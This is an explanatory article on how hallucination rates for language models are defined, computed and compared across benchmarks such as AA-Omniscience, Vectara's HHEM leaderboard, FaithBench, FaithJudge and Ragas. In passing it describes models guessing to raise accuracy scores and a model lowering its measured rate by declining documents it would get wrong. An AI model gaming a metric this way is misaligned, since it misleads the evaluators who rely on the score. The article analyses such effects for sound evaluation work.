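# Measuring Hallucination Rates in LLM Applications

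## What a hallucination rate counts

A large language model writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next, using patterns in its training text. Companies use these models in applications that answer customers' questions, summarise reports, search case law and draft medical notes. The output tends to read equally well whether it is right or wrong. A hallucination is a statement in the output that lacks support in the source text or in the facts. The source text is the documents, transcript or search results that the application gave the model. A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations, or of outputs containing one, divided by the number of items checked.

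Publishers of hallucination rates do not all count the same errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which excludes true statements that are missing from the source text. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) proposes a narrower definition that counts only confident errors. Under this definition, a model that dates a 1920 treaty to 1921 has hallucinated only if it gives the date confidently rather than as an unsure guess. A company that adopted this definition could therefore report a lower rate even if its model made just as many errors.

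### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is whether the source text supports the output. Factuality is whether the output is true, whatever text the model received. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of an unfaithful summary. The source article reports that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says the FDA rejected it. The summary contradicts the article and is also false.

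A summary can have one of these properties without the other. If the article in the example misprints the year as 2018 and the summary repeats it, the summary is faithful but false. If the article has the year right but never names the vaccine, and the summary adds that it is called Ervebo, the addition is true but unsupported. A checker that compares the summary only with the article would pass the wrong year and flag the correct name.

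In early systems, the distinction between unsupported and false statements made little practical difference. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries it examined from models of the time. Most were additions that a reader could not infer from the document, and over 90% of those additions were wrong, so flagging every unsupported statement mostly caught false ones. But some additions were true, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) noted that these could improve a summary.

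*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into two rules for labelling an answer against a short reference text. Both rules treat the answer as a set of claims, each a single checkable statement.

- Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is hallucinated if the reference fails to entail at least one claim. One text entails another if the truth of the one guarantees the truth of the other.
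- Under the factual-correctness rule, an answer is hallucinated if at least one claim contradicts the reference, or is a specific claim (a date, a name, a number) and untrue.

The choice of rule changes the result for a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks, as in the Ervebo case. It does not change the result for a bare correct answer, a correct answer with a false detail, or an answer that contradicts the reference.

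Which rule fits depends on what the application is for. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application searches a collection, such as a company's manuals or the web, for passages that match the user's question. It copies the best matches into the prompt with the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them. If the search returns an outdated manual, a model that repeats it is faithful but wrong. If the search returns the right page, the model can still misread it or add something from memory. A faithfulness check catches the misreading and the addition but not the outdated manual. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for RAG and summarisation, but they object to applying it by accident when the stated target is truth.

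### Choices behind the number

A hallucination rate can be the share of claims that are wrong or the share of responses that contain a wrong claim, and the second is usually much larger. If 2% of claims are wrong, each response contains 20 claims, and errors are independent, about a third of responses contain at least one error. Some evaluators instead measure the share of sentences that contain an error, which usually falls between the two.

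OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports errors both by claim and by response. The share of factual claims containing an error was 65% smaller for gpt-5-thinking than for its predecessor, o3, and the number of responses with at least one *major* error was 78% lower. For the faster gpt-5-main, compared with GPT-4o, the reductions were 26% and 44%. The larger improvement at response level could come from the change of unit or from the change in severity, since the claim count included minor errors and the response count left them out. Evaluators who want to keep severity separate label each error by how much harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Without these labels, a misspelt street name in a medical note counts the same as a wrong dose.

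The sampling frame, the set of prompts or conversations from which the evaluator draws the sample, can affect a hallucination rate more than the choice of model does. Valjakka and colleagues had three small models answer 300 questions from three public collections, and one annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. The hallucination rate was 72.3% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 30.3% on TriviaQA. The best and worst models differed by only 13 percentage points. The researchers warn that their sample is for comparing scorers and does not estimate how common hallucinations are.

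OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with older models used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, so its results give some indication of what users encountered. Other test sets are deliberately difficult. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions collected adversarially against GPT-4's responses. A high error rate on such questions is partly due to how they were selected.

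A grader then decides what counts as an error. The grader may be a human expert, a small trained classifier, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. For the ChatGPT comparison, OpenAI used an LLM judge with web access. Humans who independently assessed the claims agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the judge tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the humans did. That is reassuring about errors the judge might miss, but less so about correct claims it might wrongly flag. The 75% figure doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of mistake.

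### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity and specificity do separate them. Sensitivity is the share of true hallucinations that a scorer flags, and specificity is the share of sound outputs that it leaves unflagged. To calculate them, an evaluator needs a sample with trusted labels, here the human ones, and sorts each output into one of four cells by its label and whether the scorer flagged it. The counts below are summed over the 900 answers in Valjakka and colleagues' data. The scorer is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, prompted with the factual-correctness rule.

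| | Human label: hallucinated | Human label: sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Scorer flags the answer** | 354 (caught) | 76 (false alarms) |
| **Scorer does not flag it** | 47 (missed) | 423 (rightly passed) |
| **Total** | 401 | 499 |

Sensitivity is 354 out of 401, or 88%. Specificity is 423 out of 499, or 85%. The scorer flagged 430 answers, which gives a hallucination rate of 48%, close to the human figure of 45%. The rates are close even though 123 verdicts were wrong, because the 47 missed hallucinations partly offset the 76 false alarms.

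That cancelling depends on how common hallucinations are in the sample. In an application where only 2% of answers are hallucinated, the same scorer, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag about 17% of answers, nearly all of them false alarms. Statistical formulas can correct the measured rate if the scorer's sensitivity and specificity are known for the kind of output in question.

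The wording of the prompt mattered even more. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the faithfulness rule instead, it caught 397 of the 401 hallucinated answers and raised 381 false alarms. Sensitivity rose to 99%, specificity fell to 24%, and the reported rate would have been 86%. The 381 count as false alarms only if answers are judged on whether they are true. Many of them presumably contained details missing from the reference. When the researchers removed such details from a set of answers, the share of sound answers flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

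Even a strong model may not work out what the evaluator meant. Given the same answers and the same prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 49% of the answers, while GPT-5.4 flagged 86%. The human labels have limits too, because the main results rest on one person's judgement. A second annotator relabelled 300 of the answers and agreed strongly with the first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

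### What abstention does to the denominator

A model can also abstain by declining to answer or responding "I don't know." An abstention is neither right nor wrong, so the evaluator has to decide how to count it in the fraction.

SimpleQA is a convenient example because every response falls into one of three groups. The set has 4,326 questions, according to *HalluLens* (2025). OpenAI published results for gpt-5-thinking-mini and its predecessor, o4-mini, both without web access. Dividing OpenAI's figures gives the last two rows below.

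| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The older model is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini. Its error rate is about three times as high as a share of all questions, but only 1.4 times as high as a share of attempts. The share of all questions is useful to someone about to ask a question, because it measures how often a wrong answer comes back. The share of attempts is useful to someone already looking at an answer, and by that measure more than half of gpt-5-thinking-mini's answers to these questions were wrong. Errors as a share of questions not answered correctly isolate a model's habit of guessing, because they show how often it gives a wrong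 answer when it fails to give the right one.

OpenAI says models guess because most benchmarks score only accuracy. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that abstains earns nothing. Over thousands of questions, guessing earns a higher score, so developers who tune their models to such scores end up with models that guess.

A low hallucination rate has the opposite weakness. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would be useless, but it would score 0%, whether the rate is a share of all questions or only of those not answered correctly.

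### The current rates on AA-Omniscience

The most prominent rate that uses the last of those denominators comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in law, health, software, business and other fields. The model gets no documents and no search tool. Its instructions are to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then marks each answer correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right answer is 24.8, an answer of 25 is partly correct. The hallucination rate is

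$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partly correct}+\text{not attempted}}$$

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 of the question set. The firm dropped questions that had become too easy or were in the public set, added new ones and revised faulty ones. Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists 3,000 questions, each asked once per model.

The table shows recent rates on version 1.1, all published by Artificial Analysis. The lowest three are from the current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The 11% and both 50% figures are from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026), and the GPT-6.2 figures are from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (mid-November 2026). "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

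| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | not stated | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | max | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | max | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | max | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | max | about 57% (calculated) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | max | 59% |

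Gemini 4 Carbon appears twice because its hallucination rate is 4% at one effort setting and 11% at another. A report that gives either rate without the setting is incomplete.

The rate also depends on the question set. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put that model's rate at 15% on the earlier questions. Four weeks later, the model's rate was 4% on version 1.1 at the same effort, while GPT-6 Astra's only fell from 51% to 50%. A trend line drawn through both versions would show an improvement in Google's model that could come entirely from the change in questions.

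The hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.2 is calculated from two figures on Artificial Analysis's results page, an accuracy of 79% and a net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect) of 67. Together they imply wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, or roughly 57% of the 21% it did not get right. The same arithmetic for Claude Opus 5.5, with a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, implies wrong answers to about 17% of all questions. Fable gives fewer wrong answers overall because it gets more questions right, but its hallucination rate is higher because it is a little more likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

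LFM3-1.7B, which its name suggests is a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the list. A small model can have a low rate because its limits can be easier to recognize. OpenAI notes that a model with no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas one with some Māori must judge how reliable its answer is.

### Why a test from memory does not predict an application's rate

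AA-Omniscience and the SimpleQA runs above are closed-book tests, in which the model answers from memory. An application with documents or search changes the task, because the prompt may contain the fact the model lacks. Errors then come mostly from failing to find the right passage or departing from what it says.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored the same models under several of these conditions. The models are now old, but the comparison is still relevant to whether performance on one skill predicts performance on another. The scores are percentages of responses judged accurate, so higher is better.

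| Model | From memory | With search | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 60.0 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 |

o3 scored 41 points higher than GPT-5 mini when answering from memory, but 22 points lower when given a document. Gemini 2.5 Flash was far behind Gemini 3 Pro from memory, but the two were within the margin of error on documents. The columns use different questions, so only the order of the models within each column is worth comparing. Accuracy also counts an abstention as a failure, which may explain part of GPT-5 mini's low score from memory. Even so, a buyer who used the from-memory scores to choose between o3 and GPT-5 mini for a document assistant would have picked the worse model.

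The size of an improvement does not carry over from one set of prompts to another either. In OpenAI's tests on SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of questions wrong and o3 answered 46% wrong, a reduction of about an eighth. On prompts resembling real ChatGPT use, with browsing on, the share of wrong claims was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. Browsing probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because on other prompts that called for long answers, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 both with and without browsing. Short, obscure questions and long, open-ended ones seem to produce different errors even when the model answers from memory.

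Jackson and colleagues argue that memory still matters once a model has tools, because a model that does not recognise an acronym will search for the wrong thing, and one that misjudges its own knowledge may not search when it should. Both points seem right, and a model that tends to guess could well do so when a search returns nothing. But how often searches return nothing depends on the document collection and on what users ask, and a closed-book test includes neither. A model with a 59% rate on AA-Omniscience could therefore have a low rate in an assistant whose documents cover most questions, and one with a 4% rate could have a high rate in a document assistant.

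## Vectara's leaderboard: one classifier scoring summaries

Vectara, a company that sells software for building RAG applications, has published hallucination rates for language models since 2023. Its leaderboard tests only the step of RAG after search. Each model receives the same documents, one at a time, and writes a summary of each. A small classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), compares every summary with its document. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that HHEM classifies as unsupported by the document, so it measures faithfulness rather than factuality.

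Vectara has a commercial interest in these rankings. It sells access to HHEM and to a program that corrects hallucinations, and it ended its announcement of the current leaderboard by offering both to readers. It has also ranked its own language model, Mockingbird-2-Echo. Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*, which reproduces Vectara's documentation from August 2025, lists the model in fifth place with a hallucination rate of 0.9%.

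### How HHEM scores a summary

Classifiers like HHEM grew out of research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another. The training data are labeled pairs of texts. Suppose a news report says that an explosion at a chemical plant hurt six people. The statement "An explosion injured six people" follows from the report, and "An explosion killed six people" contradicts it. "An explosion injured six workers" does neither, because the report doesn't identify the six people. A hallucination detector can treat the last two statements alike, since the report supports neither. After training on many such pairs, the classifier can score new ones.

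*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers adapted this task to summaries. An early tool, SummaC, scored pairs of sentences, one from the document and one from the summary, and combined the scores. That works badly when a summary sentence draws on two places in the document, because neither place entails it alone. AlignScore compared larger chunks of text. Human-labelled examples were scarce, so MiniCheck's developers had GPT-4 write hallucinated ones for training.

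Vectara keeps the details of HHEM's training confidential, but it has disclosed that the training data included open datasets on the consistency of summaries. One source was part of RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported words. The free version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has 110 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while many of the models it grades have billions. Vectara's *HHEM v2* argued for using a classifier because LLM judges are slow, expensive and often inaccurate.

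HHEM gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and the leaderboard counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, however close it is to the cutoff. Each summary counts at most once, no matter how many errors it contains.

### Refusals and summary length

Models sometimes decline to summarise a document, and Vectara has changed how it handles this. It originally sent 1,000 documents to every model but calculated hallucination rates from only the 831 that every model summarised, so all models were scored on the same documents. It now calculates each model's rate from whichever documents that model summarised, and publishes the share the model summarised as an "answer rate".

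A model can now lower its hallucination rate by declining the articles it would get wrong. If a model that would hallucinate on 10% of articles declines half of those and summarises everything else, its answer rate is 95% and its hallucination rate falls to 5.3%. Vectara acknowledges the problem, and its launch charts left out models with answer rates below 95%, but the model in this example would meet that cutoff with its hallucination rate nearly halved.

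A longer summary has more chances to include a hallucination. Vectara reports each model's average summary length but does not adjust the hallucination rate for it. Length does not explain the largest differences between models. In the August 2025 table, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both averaged about 77 words per summary, but their hallucination rates were 1.5% and 14.3%.

The current prompt tells models to limit each summary to 20% of the article's length. That allows 43 words for a 217-word article, the median in the original set, and 4,800 words for a 24,000-word article. Long articles would therefore produce higher hallucination rates even if models made no more errors per sentence on them.

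### From short news articles to long documents

The first leaderboard used HHEM-1.0. Vectara moved to HHEM-2.0, which could handle longer documents and more languages, and then to HHEM-2.1. The documents stayed short throughout. They came mostly from news articles, and a quarter had 42 words or fewer.

In August 2025, the top 13 models had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.4%, a gap of about seven summaries across 831 documents. Vectara gave this clustering near zero as one reason for replacing the documents in late 2025.

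The new set has more than 7,700 articles on law, medicine, finance, technology and other fields, each up to 32,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Vectara classifies about half of them as highly complex. One example is a passage from a chip manual explaining how the voltages on certain pins determine the order in which a device tries to start up. Vectara does not publish the articles. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a May 2026 description by a software agency, says this is meant to stop developers from fitting their models to the test. It names the classifier as HHEM-2.3, a commercial version, so outsiders cannot inspect the scorer either.

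The table compares the August 2025 rates with those Vectara announced when it launched the new set. Developers have since released newer models, but the rates are still recent enough to show the effect of the change.

| Model | Old documents | New documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high effort), 4.9% (minimal) | over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
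| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not listed | over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not listed | 13.6% |

GPT-5's rate at least doubled, and it rose about sevenfold or more if the new figure is for high effort. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, barely changed, and the model ranked first. A buyer using the table to choose between GPT-5 at high effort and Flash-Lite would have picked GPT-5 in August and Flash-Lite a few months later.

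Vectara points out that several well-known reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had hallucination rates above 10%. One possible reason is that they draw more inferences, which the new prompt forbids. But reasoning did not always raise the rate on the old documents, where OpenAI's o3-mini, at high effort, hallucinated in only 0.8% of summaries.

Besides switching to harder documents, Vectara rewrote the prompt, changed how it treats refusals, and may have updated the classifier, so the table cannot show how much of the increase came from the documents. Comparisons within the new set are better evidence. Hallucination rates there were consistently higher on complex articles than on simple ones, and they generally rose with length. However, HHEM may make more mistakes on a chip manual than on a news story, and extra false alarms would raise the measured hallucination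 rate.

### FaithBench: experts label the disputed summaries

To find out how well detectors work on modern models, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, had people label 750 summaries from the original leaderboard. Many of the researchers worked at Vectara. The summaries covered 75 passages, each summarised by the same ten models. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked each suspect stretch of text and gave it one of three labels:

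- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that contradicts the passage, or that adds something neither supported by it nor true.
- **Benign:** a clear hallucination that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, so that a reader would accept it. The vaccine's correct name in the earlier Ebola example would fit here.
- **Questionable:** a borderline case on which people may reasonably differ.

A summary with no marked text counted as "consistent". Otherwise, it took the worst label given to any of its marked text. "Unwanted" was the worst label, followed by "questionable".

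The annotators first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements and could change their labels. Their final agreement on consistent versus unwanted summaries was 0.749 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is read on the same scale as Cohen's kappa. When questionable summaries were a separate class and benign ones counted as consistent, agreement fell to 0.582. Agreement before the discussions was sometimes as low as 0, so the final figures do not measure how often experts working independently would agree.

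The table sets the FaithBench rates beside the leaderboard's rates from August 2025. The exact versions of some models may differ between the two.

| Model | FaithBench: unwanted | FaithBench: any of the three labels | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 67% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 61% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 68% | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 83% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 77% | 5.4% |
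| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56% | 69% | 3.4% or 6.6% (two versions) |
| Phi-3 mini | 65% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Command R | 68% | 92% | 4.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 84% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 85% | 2.8% |

A model's rank can depend heavily on which labels are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third place if only unwanted hallucinations count but drops to seventh if all three labels count, because about a fifth of its summaries contained a benign addition and nothing worse. A company that wants summaries to stay strictly within the source would rank it lower than one that only wants to avoid misleading readers.

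### Why disputed summaries cannot give a population rate

FaithBench's rates are more than ten times the leaderboard's for most of these models, mainly because of how Bao and colleagues chose the passages. They ran five detectors on the leaderboard's summaries: HHEM-2.1-Open, two entailment-style classifiers from Google, and LLM judges based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They then kept passages where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. They reasoned that detectors already catch obvious hallucinations, so experts' time is better spent on the hard cases.

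This is a sensible way to find a detector's weaknesses, but it leaves out most ordinary summaries. The rate across all summaries is

$$r = d\,r_{\text{disputed}} + (1-d)\,r_{\text{undisputed}}$$

where *d* is the share of summaries that are disputed. FaithBench gives an approximate value only for the disputed rate. Suppose that rate is 50%. If 5% of all summaries are disputed and 1% of the rest contain hallucinations, the overall rate is about 3.5%. If 20% are disputed and 3% of the rest contain hallucinations, it is 12.4%. FaithBench is equally compatible with both. To choose between them, someone would have to record how many summaries were disputed and label a random sample of the undisputed ones too. Bao and colleagues warn that their rates and rankings hold only for the challenging samples.

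The selection also lowers the detectors' measured accuracy. If five detectors disagree about whether a summary is hallucinated, at least one must be wrong, so their average accuracy on that summary cannot exceed 80%. A detector whose outputs were used to choose the sample, such as HHEM-2.1-Open, is likely to score lower on it than on ordinary summaries.

Even allowing for this, the detectors did badly. Bao and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which random guessing scores 50%. They counted unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated. HHEM-2.1-Open scored 52.0%, the commercial HHEM-2.1 scored 55.3%, and GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored 56.2%. The best result, 62.3%, came from Ragas, a tool that has an LLM check an answer claim by claim. For most detectors, most errors were unwanted hallucinations that they labeled consistent.

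Because of these missed hallucinations, the very low rates on the old leaderboard may understate the true ones. A reported rate of 0.6% means that HHEM wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of that model's summaries, but it puts no similar limit on how many hallucinations HHEM missed. If HHEM caught only half of the hallucinations and raised no false alarms, a reported 1.4% would correspond to a true rate of 2.8%. FaithBench does not show what share of hallucinations HHEM catches in ordinary summaries, for the same reason that it does not give a population rate.

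### FaithJudge: an LLM judge with labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FaithBench, used its human labels to build a better scorer. FaithJudge is an LLM judge whose prompt includes other models' summaries of the same document, with the hallucinations that annotators marked in them. These examples indicate which details of the document models tend to get wrong. The researchers tested FaithJudge on FaithBench by having it judge each summary with the other nine in its prompt.

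In an example from Tamber and colleagues, the news report about the chemical plant calls the chemical made there "reportedly carcinogenic", but a summary by the model Grok-3 calls it "carcinogenic". The summary also says the plant moved from the city of Xiamen, while the report says only that it was planned for Xiamen before protests. FaithJudge flagged both changes. Each involves only a few words, and a reader who had not seen the report would have no reason to doubt them.

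The table shows balanced accuracy on FaithBench as Tamber and colleagues measured it. They left out benign and questionable summaries and combined the annotators' labels by majority vote, so their figures differ somewhat from those of Bao and colleagues. Google developed the plain prompt for its FACTS Grounding benchmark.

| Scorer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 52.6% |
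| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 65.9% |
| o3-mini at high effort, plain prompt | 68.8% |
| FaithJudge with GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| FaithJudge with o3-mini at high effort | 84.0% |

The gap between HHEM and FaithJudge reflects both FaithJudge's much larger model and its use of human labels. The two o3-mini rows differ only in the labels, which add about 15 points. On FaithBench, HHEM also does much better when another model first splits the summary into claims, but on three other datasets this made little difference or lowered its accuracy. HHEM scored between 64% and 77% on whole summaries in those datasets, well above its FaithBench result. GPT-4o with a plain prompt beat it on all three, which weakens Vectara's earlier argument that LLM judges are less accurate, but not its arguments about cost and speed.

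FaithJudge's verdicts on all 750 summaries show where it still fails.

| Human label | FaithJudge flags the summary | FaithJudge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 322 | 74 |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 |
| Benign | 34 | 50 |
| Consistent | 27 | 176 |

FaithJudge flags 81% of unwanted hallucinations (its sensitivity) and passes 87% of consistent summaries (its specificity). With more labelled examples in the prompt, sensitivity rose and specificity fell slightly. FaithJudge also flagged 34 of 84 benign additions, so a hallucination rate measured with it counts some true but unsupported statements and leaves out others.

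FaithJudge's ranking was also closer to the one based on human labels. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models, the leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order from the human labels, while FaithJudge reversed six. FaithJudge had an advantage in this comparison because it scored the same summaries that people had labelled, while the leaderboard's ranking came from its whole document set.

The main drawback of FaithJudge is that it needs human labels for every document it is used on. A company could apply it to a fixed set of test documents and reuse the labels for each new model. But for the new documents that users bring every day, the company would first have to pay people to label summaries of them.

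Vectara now runs a second leaderboard with FaithJudge, using FaithBench passages and three tasks from RAGTruth. GPT-4o's overall rate there is 15.9%, about ten times its rate on the August 2025 leaderboard. The overall rate depends on the mix of tasks it averages over. FaithJudge flagged 40% of GPT-4o's summaries of FaithBench passages, 20% of the business descriptions it wrote from structured data, 10% of its summaries of RAGTruth articles and 5% of its answers to questions. The RAGTruth documents are also a selected sample, because the researchers dropped any document on which none of the earlier models had hallucinated.

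The measured hallucination rate also depends on the judge. Tamber and colleagues scored the same 511 responses from o3-mini with three different judges, all using the FaithJudge method. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 responses, o3-mini itself flagged 64, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94, so the rate ranged from 6% to 18%. But when the three judges scored one another's responses, they all ranked Llama 4 Maverick last and differed only on whether Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini came first.

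## Ragas: checking an answer claim by claim

HHEM gives a whole summary one score, so a developer who sees a low score still has to find the faulty statement. Ragas, an open-source library for testing RAG applications, splits an answer into claims and checks each one against the text the application retrieved. Es, James and colleagues designed it for applications that have no reference answers to compare with (*Ragas*, 2023).

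The closest forerunner is FActScore, also from 2023, which split biographies into "atomic" facts and checked them against an external knowledge base. Es and colleagues noted that such a knowledge base isn't always available. Ragas checks claims against the retrieved text instead, so it measures faithfulness to that text rather than factuality, which FActScore measured.

### Splitting, checking and the formula

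An LLM receives the user's question and the application's answer, with an instruction to write one or more statements from each sentence of the answer. A second prompt contains the retrieved text and the list of statements. For each statement, the LLM writes a short explanation and then a verdict, yes or no, on whether the text supports it. The faithfulness score is

$$F = \frac{\text{claims that the retrieved text supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

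An answer with a score of 1 has no unsupported claims, and 1 − *F* is the share of its claims that are hallucinated.

The *Faithfulness* page of the Ragas library's documentation includes a one-sentence passage that gives the date (January 15, 1967) and place (the Los Angeles Memorial Coliseum) of the first Super Bowl. Suppose an assistant retrieves this passage and answers: "The first Super Bowl took place on January 15, 1967, at the Los Angeles Memorial Coliseum. The Green Bay Packers beat the Kansas City Chiefs. The score was 35–10, and the game sold out."

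| Claim | In the passage? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The first Super Bowl took place on January 15, 1967. | yes | yes |
| The first Super Bowl took place at the Los Angeles Memorial Coliseum. | yes | yes |
| The Green Bay Packers beat the Kansas City Chiefs in the first Super Bowl. | no | yes |
| The score of the first Super Bowl was 35–10. | no | yes |
| The first Super Bowl sold out. | no | no |

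The faithfulness score is 2/5, or 0.4, although four of the five claims are true. Ragas counts both the correct result of the game and the invented sell-out as unsupported.

Even the two "yes" verdicts on support involve some judgement. The passage uses the name "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game" and never mentions the Super Bowl. In the documentation, an answer that gives only the date still scores 1.0, presumably because the LLM treats the two names as referring to the same game. Most users would want that, but the original checking prompt does not specify how much outside knowledge the LLM may use, so a very strict judge could reject all five claims.

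### Agreement with human judgement

Es and colleagues tested Ragas on 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, which were too recent to be in the training data of the model they used. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page and answered it twice, once with the page's introduction and once without. Two annotators then chose the more faithful answer. Ragas, running on GPT-3.5, scored the annotators' choice higher in 95% of cases.

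This was an easy test by today's standards. In each pair, one answer drew on the source text, and the model wrote the other without it, about events not covered in its training data. Telling these answers apart is much easier than noticing one altered word in an otherwise faithful answer. The test also compared scores only within pairs, so it could not show whether a score of 0.8 meant the text supported 80% of the claims.

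Later results are weaker. Ragas had a balanced accuracy of only 62.3% on FaithBench's disputed summaries. *ragR* (2026) introduced a version of the Ragas scores for the programming language R and compared it with two human annotators on three document collections. The scores generally agreed with the annotators, but less so in identifying unsupported statements, which matters most for a hallucination rate.

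Other kinds of detector have trouble too. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six, not including Ragas, on 600 answers from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). The best had an AUROC of 0.688, meaning it had a 68.8% chance of giving a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would get 0.5. An LLM judge did worse than guessing because it tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores. Another detector, with an AUROC of 0.638, used claim splitting without any source text. It had the model answer each question five times, split the answers into claims and measured how far the claims overlapped. These results may not carry over to an application built on a much stronger model.

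The best evidence that checking an answer piece by piece helps is in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* by Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025). To choose prompts for the LLM judges in a Google DeepMind benchmark, they tested seven on about 400 human-labelled responses. In one prompt, they asked the judge for a single verdict on the whole response. In another, they asked it to label every sentence and quote the passage that supported or contradicted it. The table shows their error rates converted into sensitivity and specificity.

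| Judge | Prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | whole response | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | sentence by sentence | 68% | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | whole response | 5% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | sentence by sentence | 44% | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | whole response | 27% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | sentence by sentence | 66% | 65% |

With the whole-response prompt, GPT-4o passed nearly all the responses, including 94% of the hallucinated ones. Its accuracy was still higher with this prompt than with the other six, at 85%, because most of the responses were sound. Jacovi and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing prompts based on macro-F1, which weights performance on sound and hallucinated responses equally.

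Some of the improvement comes from the prompt's instruction to be "very strict", not just from checking sentence by sentence. A similar prompt without that instruction raised GPT-4o's sensitivity from 6% to only 47%. The labelled set contained only about 60 hallucinated responses, so small differences in sensitivity could be chance, but this rise is too large for that.

### What can go wrong in the splitting

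An answer has no single correct number of claims, so its score depends on how the LLM splits it. If the LLM merges the Super Bowl result and the game's score into one claim, the answer has four claims and scores 0.5. If it keeps them apart but splits the date into separate claims about the day, month and year, the answer has seven claims and scores 0.57. A developer who upgrades the LLM that does the splitting could therefore see the score change without any change in the application.

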